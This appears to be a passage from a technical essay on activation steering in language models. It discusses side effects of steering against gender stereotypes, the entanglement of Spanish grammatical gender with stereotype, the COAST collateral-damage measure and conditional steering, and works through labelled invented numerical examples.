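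*SteeringSafety* and the Anthropic study both report averages over whole benchmarks, which can conceal which outputs an edit suppresses. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones, and aggregate scores masked the difference. Edits can also reduce capability. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthening features that make a model refuse unsafe requests lowered its performance on several other benchmarks.

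### Matching the remedy to the cause

Side effects like these could come from the examples used to build the edit, from overlapping directions or from shared components, but none of these studies establishes which. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that directions overlap because models pack more features into their activations than there are dimensions.

Better contrast data is the appropriate fix for textual entanglement, where two properties vary together in the examples. In Ong and colleagues' results, a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in side effects, and it is mostly a shift towards more detailed or terser answers. The pattern is much weaker in unsteered answers. Perhaps the examples for behaviours such as initiative also happened to call for longer answers. If so, matching the examples for length should weaken the pattern, though Ong and colleagues didn't test this.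 For the BBQ vectors, one would similarly need to check that the training pairs include enough questions with a definite answer. For Spanish, the examples should include both *la enfermera cansada* and *el enfermero cansado*, so that the contrast never favours phrases with broken gender agreement.

Geometric entanglement calls for a protected projection, as in 2DAMA's erasure. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do something similar for steering. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the directions that the edit isn't meant to affect:

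damage = E[(f · (x' − x))²]

Here *f* ranges over the other features. Their method, COAST, looks for the least damaging edited vector that has the required value along the target direction and the same length as the original.

An invented example shows the choice, ignoring the requirement about length. The edit must move an activation by 1 along the stereotype direction (1, 0). Agreement lies along (0.6, 0.8), and another feature lies along (0, 1). The last column adds the two squared changes.

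| Edit | Change in agreement | Change in the other feature | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the plain push | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| (1, −0.75), full protection for agreement | 0 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| (1, −0.29), least total damage | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.22 |

The edit with the least total damage still changes agreement by 0.37. If damage to agreement counted ten times as much as damage to the other feature, the best edit would be about (1, −0.65), which changes agreement by only 0.08. The framework allows such weights, but in practice COAST gives more weight to directions where activations are large in a sample of reference text. If that text is English, COAST would probably do little to protect Spanish agreement.

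In Qwen2.5-14B, the estimated damage correlated strongly with lower accuracy on six benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy up to 20% higher than with equally effective plain steering. These results support using the measure as a guide to general ability, but they don't cover closely related behaviours such as grammatical agreement.

Protecting one direction may not be enough. In Ong and colleagues' data, the cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement of it explained 23%. One reason is that a cosine is the same both ways round, while many side effects aren't. Their own forecast uses

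effect of *i* on *j* ≈ r_j · (W v_i)

where *v_i* is the steering direction, *W* estimates how later layers transform it, and *r_j* is the direction that best predicts behaviour *j* in ordinary text. Suppose that W leaves vectors unchanged, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), r₁ = (1, −0.5) and r₂ = (0.5, 1). Steering the first behaviour then raises the second by 0.5, while steering the second lowers the first by 0.5, although the two steering directions are at right angles. The cosine of 0.389 between semantic and grammatical gender is therefore only a rough guide to what an edit would do to agreement.

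The edited model still needs to be tested, even with the forecast. The forecast got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the side effects it predicted to be largest. The paper contrasts this with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign, but its appendix shows that the plain cosine reached 66% to 75%. The difference between the forecast and the plain cosine is too small to be statistically clear.

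When the same components affect both properties, the best remedy is to intervene elsewhere. Anthropic's gender-bias feature illustrates the problem, because the contexts that activate a feature don't determine its effect on the output. Anthropic also steered the whole prompt, including the user's question, and suggests steering only the model's response. The equivalent for gender would be to edit only at the occupation word, before its signal reaches the shared neurons.

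Another option is to steer only on certain prompts. Siu and colleagues tested conditional steering, which acts only when a prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. It usually had fewer side effects than unrestricted steering and worked as well or better, but it did poorly on bias. The bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts, so the steering switched on when it shouldn't have. A gender edit would face a harder version of this problem, since it would have to act on "nurse" but leave "nurse ... she" alone.

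### Is gender a special case?

Other pairs of behaviours may be less entangled than grammatical gender and gender stereotype. In Spanish, the same words carry both grammatical gender and social expectations, so a sentence about *la enfermera* (the female nurse) can teach a model both agreement and the stereotype. Sycophancy and arithmetic have no comparable link, since a model could easily learn to flatter users from text that contains no arithmetic.

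In another respect, gender may be unusually easy to edit. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that features tied to particular words would have been enough to pass a well-known test of sparse autoencoders, in which researchers removed gender features from a classifier that guesses people's professions. Much of the gender signal is in words such as "she", but no such list of words identifies sycophancy. Success at editing gender is therefore weak evidence that the same tool can find a behaviour that isn't tied to particular words. Spanish words also signal gender, but the same word can carry both grammatical gender and a social stereotype, and the edit has to separate them.

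Small or older models may also separate features less well than current ones. The limited evidence on size doesn't clearly show that larger models do better. Siu and colleagues found similar patterns of side effects in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Ong and colleagues found significant effects in 49% of pairs in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and 33% in the 4-billion-parameter one. The larger model also tolerated stronger steering, which could explain some of the difference. None of these studies covers a frontier model from 2026.

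Counting agreement errors may also make an edit look safer than it is, because a model can keep writing *vieja* even after the edit has made that form less likely. Tone can change gradually, so a similar disturbance to it could show up in every answer.
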